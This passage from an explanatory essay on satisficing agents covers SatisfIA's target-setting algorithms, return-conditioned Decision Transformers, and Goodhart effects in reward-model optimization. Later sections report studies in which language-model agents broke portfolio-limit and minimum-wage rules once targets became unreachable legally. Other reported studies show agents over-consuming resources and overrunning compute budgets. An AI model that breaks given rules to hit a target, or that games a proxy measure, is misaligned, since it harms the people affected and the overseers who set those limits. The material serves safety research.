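*Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023), a report on an internship with Heitzig, gives an example of an agent that subtracts the rewards it receives from its target but still exceeds the target on average. The agent starts with a target of 10 and takes an action that leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it receives 15, so its new target is −5. It cannot reach that target and ends with 15. In the second, it receives 1 and then gets the remaining 9, for a total of 10. Its average total is 12.5.

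To average 10, the agent would have to end with 5 in the second state. Suppose it can choose either 9 or nothing there. The first action's interval then runs from 8 to 12.5, and a target of 10 is four-ninths of the way up. Rescaling gives the agent a new target of 4 in the second state, so it takes the 9 with probability 4/9. Its total there then averages 5, which makes its overall average 10.

But the agent could have had exactly 10 in the second state, and more than half the time it gives this up because it might have received 15 in the first. With rescaling, its total misses the target by 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for the hard update. For a task that happens only once, the hard update seems better here.

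Meeting a target on average makes more sense for tasks that recur. Suppose a household eats 21 apples a week and wants to keep 5 in reserve. If it has x apples left, it sends the robot out with a target of 26 − x. The robot meets each week's target only on average, but the household corrects for the robot's misses when it counts its apples, since too many one week lead to a lower target the next.

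Rescaling also makes Sally, the game-show contestant from the first section, hold out for 10 clips, as she must. Her target of 9 is the most she can expect at the start, so after she wins the coin toss, her new target is the top of the new range.

### When the guarantee fails or means little

The proof assumes that the agent's model is correct. Suppose the bus really arrives on time only a third of the time. The robot that takes the bus still sets itself a target of 3.75 at the market, and it now averages 1.25 apples, half of what it should. Nothing later in the task makes up for this, because the robot compares its target with what its model predicts and not with what it has received. (An agent that uses the hard update depends less on its model but more on its tally, which can also be wrong.)

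An agent also has less freedom the closer its target is to the end of the feasible range. With a target of 6 apples, the robot has only one policy, to walk and buy two packs, as a maximizer would.

Even a moderate target can lead to extreme behavior. Suppose an agent has a target of 3 and two actions, one with an interval from 0 to 2 and the other from 5 to 8. Step 1 sets the first action's target to 2 and the second's to 5. The agent takes the first action two-thirds of the time, and it then has to maximize because 2 is the most it can expect. If it takes the second, it has to minimize. In the apple example, the robot that walks to the market buys as little as it can, which is harmless, but minimizing might not be harmless in other tasks.

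One remedy is to compute the intervals from two more moderate policies instead of the maximizing and minimizing ones. An agent that reaches the edge of an interval then follows one of these moderate policies. However, the guarantee covers a narrower range of targets.

Another option is to rescale the target in step 1 as well, so that no action's target sits at the edge unless the current target does. But this increases the spread even in simple tasks. Suppose the agent can buy at most one apple a day, has two days, and wants one apple. With the original rule, it buys one on either the first day or the second and always ends with exactly one. With the extra rescaling, buying nothing on the first day has a target of 0.5 and buying an apple has a target of 1.5. The agent then tosses a coin each day, and ends with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples a quarter of the time.

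### Is it still a maximizer?

A capped-utility agent, like the pink-car AI in the first section, keeps trying to make success more certain, but an exact-target agent has no incentive to do so. If the designer asks for exactly a 95 percent chance of reaching some desired state, a plan that works 99.9 percent of the time misses the target. However, the agent may have to fail on purpose. If its only choices are a plan that always works and one that never does, it has to use the second plan 5 percent of the time.

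The safety concern is about agents that search for the plan with the highest score, because that search finds extreme plans. Some critics reply that every consistent agent maximizes something. This is trivially true, because one can always write down a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. But this function is written to fit the behavior afterward and plays no part in producing it.

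The critics also appeal to the theorem that an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it maximized an expected utility. An exact-target agent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. With a target of 9 paperclips, it rejects a sure 0 and a sure 18 but accepts a coin toss between them, which yields 9 on average. No utility function over numbers of clips can produce this pattern, because the expected utility of a coin toss is never higher than the utility of its better outcome. This doesn't settle whether an agent with such preferences would keep them if it could rewrite itself.

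### Using the freedom that remains

Usually only one policy, or very few, will achieve a maximum, but a great many will meet a target, so the agent can pick a safer one. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, added criteria for choosing the two candidate actions and widened the target from a single number to a range, which still more policies can meet.

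Good criteria are hard to find. Suppose a robot has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Under one criterion, it prefers actions whose target is near the middle of their interval, because the middle is far from both extremes. Under another, it prefers small changes each day.

| Criterion | Apples harvested each day |
|---|---|
| Target near the middle of the interval | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
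| Small daily changes | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Both, weighted equally | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple by the end |

Each criterion was meant to prevent extreme actions, but under each the robot works at its limit on at least one day. The first makes it rush and the second makes it procrastinate. Under both, the robot looks only one step ahead, so it can't account for what it will have to do later.

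Under a third short-sighted criterion, the agent prefers actions whose target is close to the current one, which is meant to reduce the spread with little computation. In the shopping example, this increases the spread instead. The agent favors the bus because its target is exactly 2.5, although choosing at random between walking and staying has only about half the standard deviation.

Dima and colleagues describe criteria that look further ahead. One is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. It is the largest entropy the agent could give to the sequence of future states. In the shopping example, a robot that walks can at most make buying one pack and buying two equally likely, which gives 1 bit. A robot that takes the bus may also miss the market, so it can make three outcomes equally likely, which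 gives about 1.6 bits. A robot that stays at home has a disordering potential of 0. An agent that prefers low disordering potential would therefore rather walk than take the bus.

Another criterion penalizes departures from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. The SatisfIA software also penalizes "power", defined as the squared width of the interval of totals the agent can still reach. The robot's power is 9 at the market and 0 once it has decided to stay at home.

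Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any of these penalties. A list of safety criteria will probably leave something out, and an agent that minimized an incomplete list would be optimizing a flawed measure again. They suggest a softer rule in which the probability of picking an action is proportional to

exp(−β × penalty),

where the penalty combines the criteria and β sets how much it matters. If β is 1, an action with a penalty of 1 is about seven times as likely as one with a penalty of 3. If β is 0, the penalty makes no difference.

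They also argue that randomness itself makes the agent safer, since an action picked at random from many adequate ones is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This holds only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones. If half of the ways to meet a target are harmful, a random choice does harm half the time, and the agent's safety then depends on the criteria.

### Several measures at once

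A shopping trip affects the household's money as well as its apples, so it makes sense to set targets for both. Each policy then has two expected totals, which together define a point on a graph. The points that policies can reach form a polygon, or a many-sided solid if there are three measures, and the target is a region instead of a number.

Such shapes may have a very large number of corners. Dima and colleagues therefore pick a few reference policies, one more than the number of measures, and work with the simpler shape they span. With two measures, this shape is a triangle, and every point in it is a weighted average of the three corners. To carry a point forward after an action, the agent keeps the weights and applies them to the corners of the new state's triangle. With one measure and two reference policies, this is the rescaling rule described earlier. If the target is a whole region,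 the agent moves its center the same way and shrinks the region if it doesn't fit.

The agent also needs more candidate actions. It picks one freely from the full list, for example because it looks safe, and one more for each corner of the triangle, to pull the average toward that corner if necessary. It then makes the free choice as likely as possible while keeping the average inside the target region. Suppose there is one measure with a target of 10, the free choice would yield 12, and the action that pulls the other way would yield 6. The agent can then take its free choice two-thirds of the time.

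The method is fast enough to be practical for fairly large models. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, and time per step in proportion to the number of actions. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. They calculate that if the policies pointed in random directions, the search would need 2d + 1 attempts on average for d measures, or 5 for two measures. Their simulations suggest that the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to d.

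Limits on risk fit into the same framework. A designer could require a delivery robot to have at least a 95 percent chance of delivering its parcel and at most a 1 percent chance of breaking something. The two probabilities are then the measures, and the target region is a small rectangle.

An agent with an "at least" target can end up having to avoid maximizing, although nobody gave it an upper limit. Its target initially runs from some number e up to the maximum, so the agent starts by satisficing on the expected total and might follow the maximizing policy. But as it shrinks its target region from step to step, the region's upper end can fall below the new maximum.

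### Learning to hit a target

All of this requires a model of the world. Many AI systems learn from experience without one, and in its first experiments, SatisfIA tried to make such systems aim for a target. Dumas adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which a program estimates the total reward it can expect from each action in each state and corrects these estimates as rewards arrive. He mostly used the deep-learning version, where a neural network makes the estimates.

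His first attempt gave the agent a fixed relative level λ at every step, where 0 means minimizing and 1 means maximizing. But λ doesn't reliably predict the final result. In one task, the agent earns 20 only if it chooses the better action twice in a row, and it chooses that action with probability λ each time. Its average is therefore 20λ², so a λ of one half yields 5 rather than 10. To get a particular total, the agent needs an overall target and a way to carry it forward from one step to the next.

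Dumas compared the hard update with rescaling, and also mixtures of the two, in three small environments:

- a repeated choice among slot machines
- a boat race on a grid, where the agent gets 3 points for crossing an arrow in the right direction and loses 1 point for any other move
- an empty room in which the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the exit

The hard update was more stable, and the agents did well only when the mixture was close to a pure hard update. Only rescaling had a proof, but the proof assumes correct values, and the program's estimates were much too low early in training.

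Such errors don't change an ordinary maximizer's choice as long as its estimates rank the actions correctly. Suppose three actions have true values of 2, 5 and 8, but the agent estimates them at 1, 2.5 and 4. A maximizer still picks the best one. An agent with a target of 5 should pick the middle action, but its highest estimate is only 4. When every estimate falls below the target, Dumas's program takes the action with the highest estimate, which here gets it 8. Underestimating what it can achieve therefore makes an exact-target agent of this kind act just like a maximizer.

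The hard update lets the agent recover from this kind of mistake. If it receives 8 when its target was 5, its target drops to −3, and it stops collecting rewards if it can. With rescaling, the agent never subtracts the reward it received, so the error remains.

In a later version, Dumas trained the upper and lower estimates separately. After 100,000 training steps in the slot-machine and boat-race environments, the policies had settled but the estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as the hard update, which had gained nothing from the extra training. This fits the explanation that inaccurate estimates were the problem. Neither method worked well in the empty room, where Dumas suspects that the two estimates came from different experiences, since one policy mostly stayed in a corner while the other headed for the exit.

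Dumas concluded that the method wasn't yet stable enough to replace ordinary Q-learning. These were small experiments from 2023, and they provide more evidence about how hard it is to learn accurate values than about whether aiming for a target is safe. None of them tested whether the agents did less harm than maximizers.

### From targets to human power

After these experiments, Heitzig's group switched from learning to planning with a known model. This led to the algorithm and proof described above, and then to the version for several measures. Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which learning did work for a single measure.

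Heitzig has since moved from satisficing with several criteria to formalizing human empowerment and disempowerment, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile page, *Jobst Heitzig*. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an agent that tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar objective more systematically from a list of desirable properties.

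The agent doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants. For each possible goal, it estimates the probability C that the person would achieve it if they tried, with some discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, has four goals with a probability of one half each, which comes to 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the agent for making people's options more reliable.

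The agent combines different people's power by giving the most weight to those with the least. With one of the simplest settings, two people with 3 bits each count as 2 bits together, while one person with 5 bits and another with 1 bit count as about 0.9 bits.

This objective has no target, and more human power is always better. SatisfIA started from the premise that nobody should task a powerful AI with maximizing a function, so the new approach drops a central part of the old one. The agent still optimizes softly. It picks actions at random, favoring better ones, and a parameter controls how strongly it favors them. At a high enough setting, the agent is practically a maximizer. Heitzig and Potham keep the parameter finite to avoid the risks of over-optimization, and in 2025 they suggested that such an agent might be safer than one that maximizes a utility function directly. The 2026 paper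 works out the theory and leaves large-scale estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper.

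## Do AI systems given a target amount stop there?

SatisfIA's agents work out what they can achieve before they aim at a target, but some other AI systems receive the target as an input. Some of these are neural networks that learn from recorded behavior and take the desired total as a number. Others are language-model agents, which read a description of their task, act through tools, and can receive a target in plain words. In tests, neither kind has reliably stopped at the stated amount.

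### Asking for a return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains networks on recorded episodes, which can come from a mediocre or even a random player. Each step of the record holds the state, the player's action and the reward. *Decision Transformer* replaces the reward with the "return-to-go", the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the episode. If an apple picker collected 2, 0 and 3 apples in three steps, the returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3.

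The network learns to predict each action from the latest states, actions and returns-to-go, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. It only learns what players did in episodes that went on to earn a particular amount, and the training doesn't reward it for earning more.

To use the network, someone enters the total they want, which becomes the first return-to-go. After each action, the program subtracts the reward that has just arrived, which is the hard update again. A robot that should pick 9 apples might do this:

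| Step | Return-to-go before | Apples picked | Return-to-go after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In a fourth step the return-to-go would be 0, and the robot would act like the recorded pickers who got no more apples, perhaps by standing still. But if it had picked 7 apples in step 2, its return-to-go would have dropped to −2. The records contain no negative values, because nobody can pick a negative number of apples, so the network has no example of how to respond to an overshoot.

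Chen and colleagues tried a wide range of requests and found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. The two matched almost perfectly in the Atari game Pong and for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In another Atari game, Seaquest, the network could exceed the best recorded episode when the requested return was high enough.

We can work out how much optimization pressure a request exerts. With unlimited records, the network's probability of taking action a in state s after a request for g is

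β(a | s) × P(g | s, a)/P(g | s).

Here β(a | s) is how often the recorded players took action a in state s, P(g | s, a) is how often they then earned g, and P(g | s) is how often players in that state earned g overall. Since P(g | s, a) is at most 1, no action becomes more than 1/P(g | s) times as likely as it was in the records. If a quarter of the players earned g, the limit is a factor of four, or 2 bits. The network therefore stays close to the recorded players' behavior when asked for a common result, but can depart much further from it as the requested result becomes rarer.

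### Luck in the records

The network copies players who earned the requested amount, including those who earned it by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a choice between a sure reward of 1 and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The recorded players chose among the three at random.

Two-thirds of the players who ended up with 1 had taken the sure reward, and the other third had gambled and won. A network asked for 1 copies this mixture, so it gambles a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the players who gambled and lost never appear among those who ended up with 1.

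Paster and colleagues prove that a network of this type can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a recorded episode reached the goal gives no information about how chance events turned out. A reward of 1 doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that gambled and received that reward must have won.

The paper's remedy, ESPER, groups episodes so that an episode's group gives no information about its luck, then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the gambling example, every episode with the bad gamble gets the label −2.5, even if the player won. Only episodes with the sure reward get the label 1, so a network asked for 1 always takes the sure reward.

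Paster and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player wins by building a 128 tile. The ordinary Decision Transformer won 57 percent of its games at best, compared with 81 percent for ESPER. People could set ESPER to win anywhere from about 30 to 80 percent of the time. This makes ESPER an exact-target agent, since the request fixes only its average win rate.

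### When requests work

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives three conditions under which a network earns close to the requested return. The training data must include that return from every starting state, the environment must be nearly deterministic, and the return-to-go (the return still to be earned) must fall at each step by exactly the reward received.

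If nothing in the world happens by chance and the records are unlimited, the network hits the target exactly. It only takes actions that some recorded player took before earning exactly the amount that remains. Since the same actions always have the same results, the network can also earn that amount. This stays true after every step, so the remaining amount is 0 at the end.

With some chance in the world, the average shortfall is at most

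ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The number ε is the largest probability that a step has an unusual result, and α is the smallest share of recorded episodes, from any starting state, that earned the requested amount. For a task with 10 steps and an α of 0.1, an ε of 0.001 limits the shortfall to 1.2 out of a possible 10. An ε of 0.01 gives a limit of 12, which says nothing.

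This formula doesn't limit overshooting. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added, one slot machine pays 1 with a probability of 90 percent and another does so with a probability of 10 percent. The recorded players used the better machine only a tenth of the time. When asked for 1, the network uses each machine half the time and averages 0.5, although always using the better machine would average 0.9. When asked for 0, it almost always chooses the worse machine but still overshoots, averaging 0.11, because that machine sometimes pays.

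Unusual requests can also require enormous amounts of data. In another of their examples, the number of episodes needed for a task of H steps grows as 10^(H/2), which is ten billion for 20 steps. The network also can't, in general, combine the good parts of different episodes. Suppose one picker had a good morning and a bad afternoon, and another had the reverse. A planning method could join the two good halves, but the network may never do so, because no single record shows that total. This is a drawback when the goal is a high score, but it may help with restraint, since the network stays near recorded behavior.

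### Networks that hardly respond to the request

Later tests were less encouraging than those in 2021. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained a Decision Transformer to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The model overshot every target they tried, and its return-to-go fell far below zero.

They trace this to the network's attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next action. The contributions have to add up to 1, and nearly all of that went to the states, leaving little for the returns-to-go.

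Tanaka and colleagues' own design, RADT, handles the returns-to-go separately and feeds them in at every layer, so the network can't leave them out. It reduced the average gap between requested and achieved returns by 55 percent for simulated robots and 34 percent for Atari games.

The newest measurements come from Yang and Zhang's *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026). They used nine datasets from three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100. They requested a range of returns from each method and calculated the root-mean-square difference between the requested and achieved returns.

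| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 |
| RADT | 18.6 |
| QT | 34.2 |
| QCS | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 |

QT and QCS combine the Decision Transformer with an estimate of each action's value, and they train the network to prefer valuable actions. This raises their best scores but makes them worse at following requests. For the Walker robot with partly expert records, QT had an error of 64. If the requests run evenly from 0 to 100, a network that always scored 113, QT's usual best, would have an error of 69. So QT was close to simply maximizing its score regardless of the request.

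Yang and Zhang report that many of these networks hardly respond to the requested score in HalfCheetah, where Chen and colleagues had found an almost perfect match between requested and achieved scores. The error figures alone can't show whether a network responds, because they also count requests for scores it can't reach. On one set of HalfCheetah records, the Decision Transformer's best score is about 37 and its error is 31. A network that met every request up to 37 and scored 37 on all higher ones would have an error of 29, while one that always scored 37 would have an error of 32.

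Q-ALIGN DT, Yang and Zhang's own method, also estimates the value of actions but uses the estimate differently. During training, it shifts the requested return up or down and compares the network's actions before and after. It corrects the network if a higher request led to a less valuable action or a lower request led to a more valuable one. With this method, HalfCheetah runs faster when the request is higher and moves more cautiously when it is lower.

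The same network can still act moderately or as a maximizer, depending on how much someone requests. Yang and Zhang prove, under idealized assumptions, that as the request grows without limit, Q-ALIGN DT comes to pick whichever action has the highest estimated value. They consider this an advantage, because the network doesn't behave erratically when a request exceeds anything in its records. Researchers also usually test such networks with very large requests, since these tend to produce the highest scores.

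### Keeping two quantities steady

A language-model agent can be told that too much is as bad as too little, so it might stop more sensibly. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten trials of 100 steps on each of four tasks.

In the simplest task, the model has to keep one quantity near a target while random changes push it up and down. At each step, it reads the current level and replies with the number of units to consume. It also sees its reward, which is highest at the target and falls as the level moves away in either direction. Both models mostly kept the quantity near the target.

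Both did much worse when they had to keep two independent quantities, A and B, near their targets. They often did well at first, then began to consume one of the two without limit. This is part of GPT-4o mini's worst published run:

| Step | Units of B consumed | Amount of B above target |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 287 |
| 29 | 10 | 298 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 32 | 20 | 327 |
| 33 | 25 | 354 |
| 97 | 315 | 10,342 |
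| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

The model should have consumed no B in any of these steps, but by step 100 it had built up a surplus of almost 11,000. It hadn't simply lost track of the task, because after step 99, A was 6 units below its target, and in step 100 the model consumed exactly 6 units of A.

In another run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for 41 steps, then began to consume too much B and finished 227 units above the target.

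A third task has two quantities, A and B, with no upper targets, but each extra unit of a quantity is worth less than the one before. The model can collect only 10 units per step in total, and should therefore collect similar amounts of both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into A from step 11 onward and finished with 1,076 of A and 154 of B. If the value of each quantity were the square root of its amount, this would be worth about 45, compared with about 50 for an even split. An explicit hint to balance the two improved the results considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

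The fourth task is to harvest a resource that regrows. One model took so much that it slowed the regrowth, although it never used up the resource. The other let the resource build up to its maximum and then harvested too little.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate the kinds of failure rather than rank the models. They call the failures with two quantities systematic, but add that some runs succeeded to the end. So the tests show that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

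They suggest that the models may fall back on maximizing a single quantity when uncertain or in conflict, or that the models may imitate their own recent replies. The second explanation seems to fit the published runs better. GPT-4o mini's consumption of B rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, as if it were continuing a number series. In one of the balancing runs, its replies went from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on until they reached 0 and 10, where they stayed. A model that was only maximizing one quantity could have gone straight to 10.

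Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suspect in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the same habit may explain a result from a slot-machine experiment by Seungpil Lee and colleagues. Language models in that experiment went bankrupt much more often when they could set their own target amounts and bets.

If self-imitation is the cause, a target in the instructions may have little effect after a long run of similar steps, even if the model understands the target. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini are small models from 2024, so these results may not apply to current models.

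### When the target moves out of reach

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight newer models on business tasks such as managing a portfolio or setting wages. Each task has a rule the agent must not break, such as a limit on how much of a fund it may put into one risky asset. The agents act through software tools, so the researchers could check whether an agent followed most rules by looking at the numbers it entered, regardless of what it wrote about them.

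In the part of the study on targets, agents worked through 30 periods and could remember earlier ones. Their performance target became more demanding every ten periods. Other agents did the same task with the target fixed at its starting level.

In the wage task, the legal minimum wage was 2,320 yuan a month, but in the last ten periods the agent's cost target corresponded to a wage of 2,200 yuan, so the agent could no longer meet it legally. In period 11 of the portfolio task, the target moved beyond what a legal trade could achieve.

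No agent broke the rule in the first ten periods of either task, or in periods 11 to 20 of the wage task. The table gives the percentage of decisions that broke the rule in the remaining periods, not counting cases where the agent did nothing.

| Model | Portfolio, periods 11–20 | Portfolio, periods 21–30 | Wages, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 96.7 | 66.7 |
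| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 93.3 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90 | 76.7 | 70 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| GLM-5 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Average | 87.5 | 84 | 43.8 |

Agents with a fixed target broke neither rule in any of the 30 periods, which is some evidence that a modest target keeps an agent within its limits. But Ling and colleagues counted broken rules, not how far agents exceeded their targets, so an agent might have gone well past its target without breaking a rule.

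Ling and colleagues conclude that sustained pressure causes the violations. The comparison shows that changing the target caused them, but not that the pressure had to be sustained. Seven of the eight models went from no violations to at least 90 percent as soon as the portfolio target became impossible to meet legally. They might have done the same if the target had been that high in period 1. A third group with a fixed but impossible target would have separated the two explanations.

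Like the gambler who needs $100, the agents couldn't reach the target with the safe options. Most of them put meeting the target ahead of following the rule. In the wage task, GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 followed the rule and accepted the shortfall.

A larger part of the study used 828 separate cases with no memory between them. The cases also covered deception, discrimination and misuse of private data. All eight models broke rules in some cases, at rates from 8.5 percent for GLM-5 to 40.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 10.7 percent.

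Models broke some rules without being asked to. When given only a return goal, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded the portfolio limit 92 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 94 percent, but all eight models kept to the limit every time a user openly asked them to exceed it. Models broke the minimum wage rule in at most 25 percent of cases when given only a cost goal, but in 44 to 100 percent when a user asked them to. So a model that refuses an open request to break a rule may still break it in pursuit of its goal, depending on the rule.

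Good results on separate cases also didn't predict how the models behaved as targets rose. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 each exceeded the portfolio limit in 2 percent of the separate cases where they had just a return goal. Once the target could not be reached within the rules, GPT-5.4 exceeded the limit every time and GLM-5 at least 90 percent of the time.

These findings are the most relevant to current systems because GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 are both from 2026. The findings do not cover the stronger models that companies have released since.

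### Stopping too late and too early

An agent can also overrun a target without breaking any rule, by continuing to work. *SimulCost* (2026) tests whether language models can choose settings for physics simulations without wasting computing time. A finer grid or a shorter time step makes a simulation more accurate but slower to run. The result is good enough once it "converges", meaning that further refinement would barely change it.

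Experts who read the models' reasoning and the simulation logs found that some models reached convergence early but kept looking for the best possible settings, even though their instructions stated that every attempt added to the cost. Suppose the first acceptable run costs 10 units and the model then tries three more settings at 8 units each. The total rises to 34, and the model has gained at most a setting that costs 2 units less per run.

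Other models stopped too soon. They treated convergence as the only sign of success and ignored warnings such as a suspiciously high or low cost or a physically odd result. A third group started with much finer settings than the task required, so they exceeded the required accuracy without making any extra attempts.

A rule to stop at the first acceptable result would prevent needless searching but not the other two failures. It would make premature stopping more common if the test for "acceptable" omitted a requirement. As with the students' programs that shopped for a television, the right time to stop depends on the resources another attempt would use and how much it might save. *SimulCost* finds that language models are poor at judging this, so designers may have to build the stopping rule outside the model.

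## Does stopping at a target limit the damage from a flawed measure?

An agent that stops reliably at its target can still do harm if it measures the wrong thing. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people optimize hard for it. For example, students who know more usually score higher on exams, but a student under enough pressure may cheat and score higher without knowing more.

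A proxy often works well in ordinary conditions and fails at extremes, so it may make sense to pursue it up to some point and then stop.

### Ten liters a day

Suppose a robot waters a garden, and its designers measure its work by the liters it pumps each day. If it pumps x liters, the true benefit to the garden is 20x − x². The benefit peaks at 100 when the robot pumps 10 liters, drops to 0 at 20 liters, and reaches −300 at 30 liters, the most the pump can deliver.

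| Target in liters | Benefit if the robot pumps exactly the target | Average benefit if it pumps a random amount between the target and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84 | −12 |
| 10 | 100 | −33 |
| 14 | 84 | −65 |
| 25 | −125 | −208 |
| 30 (maximizer) | −300 | −300 |

A robot that pumps exactly its target does well if the target is near the peak. Missing the peak by 4 liters reduces the benefit equally in either direction. The direction matters for large misses, though, because a target far too low leaves the garden dry, with a benefit of 0, while one far too high drowns it.

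A robot that treats its target as a minimum does harm on average even with a target of 6, because many of the amounts it might choose are far beyond the peak. A capped-utility agent has the same problem, since it is indifferent among all amounts above its cap.

Hitting the target only on average isn't enough either. If the robot pumps μ liters on average with a standard deviation of σ, the average benefit is 20μ − μ² − σ². A robot that pumps 30 liters every third day and nothing on the other days averages 10 liters, but its average benefit is −100.

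### The rise and fall of true quality

Researchers have measured similar curves in language models. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a "reward model" to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead of people to label 100,000 comparisons, then used those labels to train and check smaller reward models. They optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. As optimization continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

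One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the resulting answers have moved from the language model's original ones. (The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The true score changes by

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain disappears at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000.

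For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that don't use a separate reward model.

Random error in the proxy wouldn't be enough to cause this fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality on average, however high the score is, so stopping at a target would only sacrifice quality. Gao and colleagues think the fall occurs mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may give a rambling answer a high score.

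### Following a faulty compass

Optimizing a flawed measure harder doesn't always lead to worse results. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) collected 30,400 results from small simulated worlds with randomly chosen true and proxy rewards. In 19.3 percent of cases, the true reward eventually fell as the agent optimized the proxy harder. In the rest, an agent that maximized the proxy did at least as well as one that stopped earlier.

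The explanation is geometric. Imagine someone who wants to go north but has a compass that points northeast. Following the compass across an open room takes them further north. If they reach a wall that runs east and slightly south, they can still make progress by the compass by walking east along it, but this takes them away from their goal. In reinforcement learning, the person's position represents how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the walls represent the limits of what any policy can achieve.

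This suggests when to stop. If the compass is wrong by at most θ degrees, any direction within 90 − θ degrees of compass north is within 90 degrees of true north, so it can't lead south. Walking one meter at an angle φ to compass north gives cos φ meters of progress by the compass. The person should therefore stop when walking a meter gives less than cos(90° − θ) = sin θ meters of progress by the compass.

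With an error of up to 45 degrees, the limit is 0.71 meters of progress per meter walked. A wall that runs 10 degrees south of east is 55 degrees from the compass direction, so walking along it yields 0.57 meters of progress per meter, which is below the limit, and the person stops. If the wall runs 10 degrees north of east, walking along it yields 0.82 meters, and they can continue.

This rule uses the rate of progress instead of a target amount. It prevented the fall in every experiment, but the agent lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The agent stops as soon as any true reward consistent with the assumed error could start to fall, even if the actual one is still rising. The rule also needs a reliable limit, θ, on the proxy's error. If θ is too large, the agent stops too early, and if it is too small, the agent may do as much damage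 as one that never stops.

### Training to a threshold

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested thresholds directly in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a real person's reply, and another measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and variety as a stand-in for true quality. As either proxy rose, this average rose and then fell. They call the proxy score at the peak a "proxy point".

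They then trained models to hold both scores at their proxy points while staying as close as possible to the original model. During training, a program compares each score with its proxy point and gives the score more weight if it is too low and less if it is too high. The weight can become negative. The training process therefore responds to the gap between each score and its proxy point, but the finished model does not track its scores.

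Models trained this way reached the highest quality, slightly ahead of models that treated the thresholds as minimums and overshot one of them. Both did better than models trained the ordinary way and models trained only to hit the thresholds, with no reward for staying close to the original model. This suggests that thresholds alone aren't enough, though the methods also differed in how they weighted the scores.

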